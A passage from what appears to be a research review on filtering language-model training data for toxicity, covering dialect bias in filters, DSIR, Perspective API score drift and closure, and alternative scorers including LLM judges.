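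Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence they would have kept describes how doctors examine a wart. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably raised these figures. Two annotators also can't represent the groups concerned.

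### People and automatic judges on rewritten text

Rewriting could avoid some of these losses, but the rewrite with the best automatic score may be one that people dislike. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had the same model detoxify 60 English texts twice, once changing only the words marked as harmful and once with freedom to rewrite the whole sentence. All 31 raters compared every pair without knowing which version was which.

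They preferred the full rewrite for 39 texts and the narrow edit for 15, with no clear winner for six. Narrow edits often left the insult in place. For example, the model removed only the swear word from "You're a fucking waste of space." One edit changed "dumb comment" to "thoughtful comment", which reversed the meaning. Full rewrites sometimes changed too much, turning an accusation of fraud into an offer to clear up a misunderstanding.

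Park then ranked 30 of the pairs by a weighted mix of toxicity reduction, as measured by Perspective, and similarity to the original. The narrow edit ranked higher in 26 pairs with all the weight on similarity, in 10 with equal weights, and in 7 with all the weight on toxicity. HSPD's equal weighting therefore influenced which rewrites were rated best.

GPT-4o was not a reliable substitute for human judges either. It agreed with the human majority on 67% of the pairs where both had a clear preference, but both usually preferred the full rewrite, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.07, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

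### DSIR and possible remedies

Welbl and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and the two 2026 audits did not test DSIR. Stranisci and Hardmeier list it in their survey of filtering strategies but left it out of their experiment. DSIR's toxicity test on GPT-2 used only automatic scorers.

Importance resampling may filter out dialect because it weights documents by their word counts. If an AAE spelling such as "gon" is five times rarer in the target than in the pool, three uses cut a document's weight to 1/125, even if the document is friendly. A target of formal prose should therefore lower the weight of documents written in dialect. The evidence from similar filters is mixed, though. Deas and colleagues found that two of the three filters that did not disfavour AAE used Wikipedia as a reference for high quality.

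DSIR also has a possible advantage over a toxicity cut-off, because the developer decides what goes into the target. If a tenth of the target is civil AAE, DSIR is designed to select text with roughly the same share. Xie and colleagues suggested that this kind of use could reduce bias, and they mention collecting more text on underrepresented groups. The target would need genuine examples, preferably chosen by native speakers, since including advertisements that imitate AAE would lead DSIR to select more imitations.

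For methods that use a toxicity scorer, Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation and training techniques that tolerate biased labels, though they note that existing techniques are far from perfect. Applying the cut-off separately within each dialect would keep the AAE share of the invented pool at 10% under every rule, but it would require a reliable way to identify dialects, and the classifier that Deas and colleagues checked is not reliable enough. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often their filters flag each group, which would reveal the problem but not correct it.

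Welbl and colleagues' results support a more immediate remedy of filtering the training text lightly and also filtering the output. With a training-filter cut-off of 0.2 and the output filter, toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.16, compared with 0.41 for the strictest training filter alone. The lighter training filter kept 85% of C4, while the strictest kept 22%. Before output filtering, the lightly filtered model's LAMBADA accuracy was 48.5%, close to the unfiltered model's 50.1%. An output filter can still suppress harmless text about minorities, so a developer would need people to check what it rejects.

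## What changes when the toxicity scorer changes

The original DAPT experiment used the Perspective API to sort the test prompts into toxic and non-toxic, pick the training documents, and grade the trained model. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used Perspective in their research, 18 of which critiqued the tool.

### Selecting and grading with the same scorer

We can write a document's score as

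$$s = t + e$$

where $t$ is how toxic the document really is and $e$ is the scorer's error. Some of the documents with the lowest $s$ have a low $t$, and others only have a strongly negative $e$. If the same scorer then grades the model, it repeats those errors, and the result looks better than it is.

The correlation between two scorers gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with correlation $r$, documents that score $d$ standard deviations below the mean on the first scorer will average only $r \times d$ below it on the second. The lowest 2% on the first scorer average 2.42 standard deviations below the mean. With a correlation of 0.6, about what Kang and colleagues measured between Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, the same documents would average only 1.45 below it on the second. Real scores don't follow bell curves, but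 the direction matches the GPT-2 test, in which lowest-toxicity selection lost most of its lead over random selection when scored with Moderation.

Using Perspective for both selection and grading gives lowest-toxicity selection an advantage over DSIR. DSIR's target in *Get more for less* was 2,500 texts with toxicity values of 0.1 or less, so a scorer's errors could affect its selection only by changing the target's word frequencies.

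Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem across the field. Researchers labelled training data with Perspective, tested models against Perspective's scores, and reported close agreement as success at detecting toxicity. A model that had learned Perspective's bias against a dialect would do well on such a test.

### The same text scored again

Perspective also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023, and many fell into a lower toxicity band than before.

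| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

When the toxicity scorer changed, the number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

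Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for prompts containing swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, which the older version had missed. The newer version may well be more accurate, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

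Many researchers made the problem worse by scoring new continuations but keeping the 2020 prompt labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated only the continuation scores, the models looked less toxic. Measured toxicity rose again, especially on toxic prompts, when they also updated the prompt labels. This is probably because relabeling removed the harmless prompts from the toxic group, and the remaining ones were more likely to lead to toxic text.

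They also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change moved a model past several others. Hartmann and colleagues describe the HELM rankings as inverted, but that is too strong, because the least toxic models barely moved.

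### How rescoring changed the comparison of methods

The shifts were larger for detoxification methods. Liu and colleagues published results for several methods on GPT-2 Large in 2021, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The newer figures come from *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), a second paper by the team that rescored HELM.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, 2021 | Same, 2023 | Toxicity probability, 2021 | Same, 2023 |
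|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large unchanged | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The four methods ranked in the same order, but DAPT's measured reduction in toxicity probability rose from 31% in 2021 to 64% in 2023, and GeDi's lead over it shrank from 14 points to 3. The way the metric is calculated explains little of this change. Assuming every prompt carries the same risk, DAPT's reduction in the risk per continuation still grew from 39% to 67%.

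One possible explanation is that the newer version produced fewer false positives. These make up a larger share of a detoxified model's flagged text, so removing them would lower its measured toxicity by a larger proportion. The gain does not rule out circularity in DAPT's results, because the newer scorer was still Perspective and may have missed many of the same kinds of toxicity as the version that chose the training text.

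UDDIA, a method that works during generation, appeared less toxic than GeDi because the two were scored with different versions of Perspective. UDDIA's developers scored their own output in late 2022 but took the scores for competing methods from the 2021 paper. This gave UDDIA an expected maximum toxicity of 0.33, against 0.36 for GeDi. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, each had 0.24. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain such a large change within a few months.

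Old baselines can be misleading, as the smallest GPT-2 shows. Its expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75 in the 2020 study and 0.62 in *Get more for less*, which scored the generated text in September 2023. On non-toxic prompts, it fell from 0.51 to 0.38. The unchanged model in 2023 therefore scored about the same on non-toxic prompts as the DAPT model had in 2020 (0.37).

Other differences between the two studies may have contributed. The later one used a random 10,000 toxic prompts instead of the full set, and its toxic group may have been different if it used updated labels. Each team also generated its own text, which small differences in software or settings can affect. But both used 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and the same sampling rule, and chance differences between samples of 10,000 prompts should be tiny. Updated labels would probably have raised the later score,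 yet it fell by 0.13. That fall is also close to the 0.14 for GPT-2 Large in the table, so the change in Perspective is probably the main cause.

### The closure of the Perspective API

The best remedy for these shifts has been to rescore all the texts with the same version of Perspective. That will be impossible after December 31, 2026, when Jigsaw closes the service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and it stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026.

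Hartmann and colleagues argue that finding another scorer with a similar interface would not address the underlying problem. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without giving researchers version numbers or access to older versions, so nobody could tell whether two results came from the same version. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to add a new model to a Perspective-based benchmark on the same scale, or rerun the test to check a published score.

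They want researchers to archive Perspective scores for the major benchmarks before the shutdown, along with query dates, thresholds and any available version details, and have begun doing this with public datasets. Later researchers could use the archive to compare a new scorer with Perspective on old text, but not to score text from a new model. They also couldn't use it to recover the 2020 version of Perspective, which was used to select the original DAPT documents.

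For new work, they recommend using models with downloadable weights and explicit version numbers, and publishing the full instructions and settings of any language model used as a scorer. They also set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. The technical requirements include accepting information about the speaker and the conversation, reporting uncertainty instead of a single number, and validating each language separately. The governance requirements include independence from any company, open training data, a role for affected communities in defining toxicity, and stable funding.

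Hartmann and colleagues call the ten requirements preconditions for legitimate measurement, but a small experiment doesn't need to meet them all. A comparison of DSIR with random selection needs a stable scorer with known errors, but it can start before a publicly governed institution exists. Their warning about commercial replacements is more immediately useful. OpenAI's Moderation API does better than Perspective for some targeted groups, but OpenAI discloses little about its training or updates.

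### Open classifiers and language-model judges

Detoxify, the open classifier that UniDetox and HSPD used, is the most obvious replacement for Perspective. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which detoxifies models by changing their internal activations, also used Detoxify. It scored one set of outputs from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with both classifiers, and the scores had a correlation of 0.91.

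*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, notes that Detoxify and Perspective were trained on the same dataset. They probably share some errors, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, and choosing documents with Perspective and grading the model with Detoxify only partly removes the circularity. Perspective correlates much more weakly with Moderation, which suggests that Moderation provides a more independent check, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

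Even with the same classifier, results may not be comparable if the thresholds differ. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, counts a message as toxic if Detoxify scores it above 0.1, whereas *Breaking Bad Tokens* uses 0.5.

The immigration study instead used a language model to rate posts from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1-nano's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and Gemma3-4B's had 0.72. The researchers chose Gemma because it cost about a tenth as much. Its weights are downloadable, so others can keep using the same version.

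In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 machine-written sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten language models rated the same sentences, each using three kinds of instructions and four rating scales, for 120 combinations in total. The language models' average ratings differed from the human average by 0.16 points, while Perspective and Detoxify were 0.82 and 1.03 points below it.

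The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores to the 1-to-7 scale, so a score of 0.5 became a 4. But the original scores are estimates of how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a classifier could rank every sentence correctly and still look badly biased.

The design of a judge also affects toxicity scores. Detailed instructions with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12. The judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on a scale from −3 to 3. The choice of model made the most difference. If a study changed its judge or its scale between two training methods, a change in measurement could therefore look like an effect of the data.

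Judges do much worse when the meaning of a sentence depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation systems and general-purpose models on reclaimed slurs and found that all of them agreed poorly with human judgments. Supplying definitions improved some decisions and made others worse, and the models often repeated the definitions instead of reasoning about the context. A judge that performs well on average on isolated sentences may therefore still treat minority speech unfairly.

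### Requirements for a sound test of data selection

A fair comparison of DAPT and DSIR should use a fixed version of a scorer that was not used to choose the training text or the target sample, and preferably one trained on different data. With an open classifier, researchers can save the exact weights and rescore every model's output when they add a new method. With a closed service, they should score all the outputs at the same time and publish the texts, scores and dates. Pozzobon and colleagues also suggest keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a model is added to a benchmark. If the control scores have changed, the older outputs need rescoring too.

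Human raters should see some of the text that the scorer considers harmless, as well as the text it flags. If $f$ is the share of outputs flagged, $a$ the share of flagged outputs that people find toxic, and $b$ the share of unflagged outputs that they find toxic, the real rate is

$$f \times a + (1-f) \times b$$

Suppose that training on selected text lowers the share of outputs flagged as toxic from 4% to 2%. People confirm 80% of the flagged outputs as toxic before training and 60% after. The model also picks up politely worded contempt, which raises the toxic share of the unflagged outputs from 0.5% to 1.5%. The real toxicity rate falls from 3.7% to 2.7%, a reduction of 27%, while the flagged share falls by 50%. The people who rated the SGEAT models saw only the texts that Perspective had scored highest, so they had little chance of finding toxicity that it had missed.

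Direct comparisons by people also remain usable after a scorer such as Perspective changes. Liu and colleagues showed raters pairs of continuations for 120 prompts, and the raters judged the DExperts text less toxic more often than the DAPT text.

The test also needs more than one set of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts selected its sentences by their Perspective scores, so the set reflects what the 2020 version scored as toxic. At equal loss, the steered 4chan model clearly beat the clean one only on ToxiGen, so a study that used only one of the two sets could have reached either conclusion, depending on which set it used.
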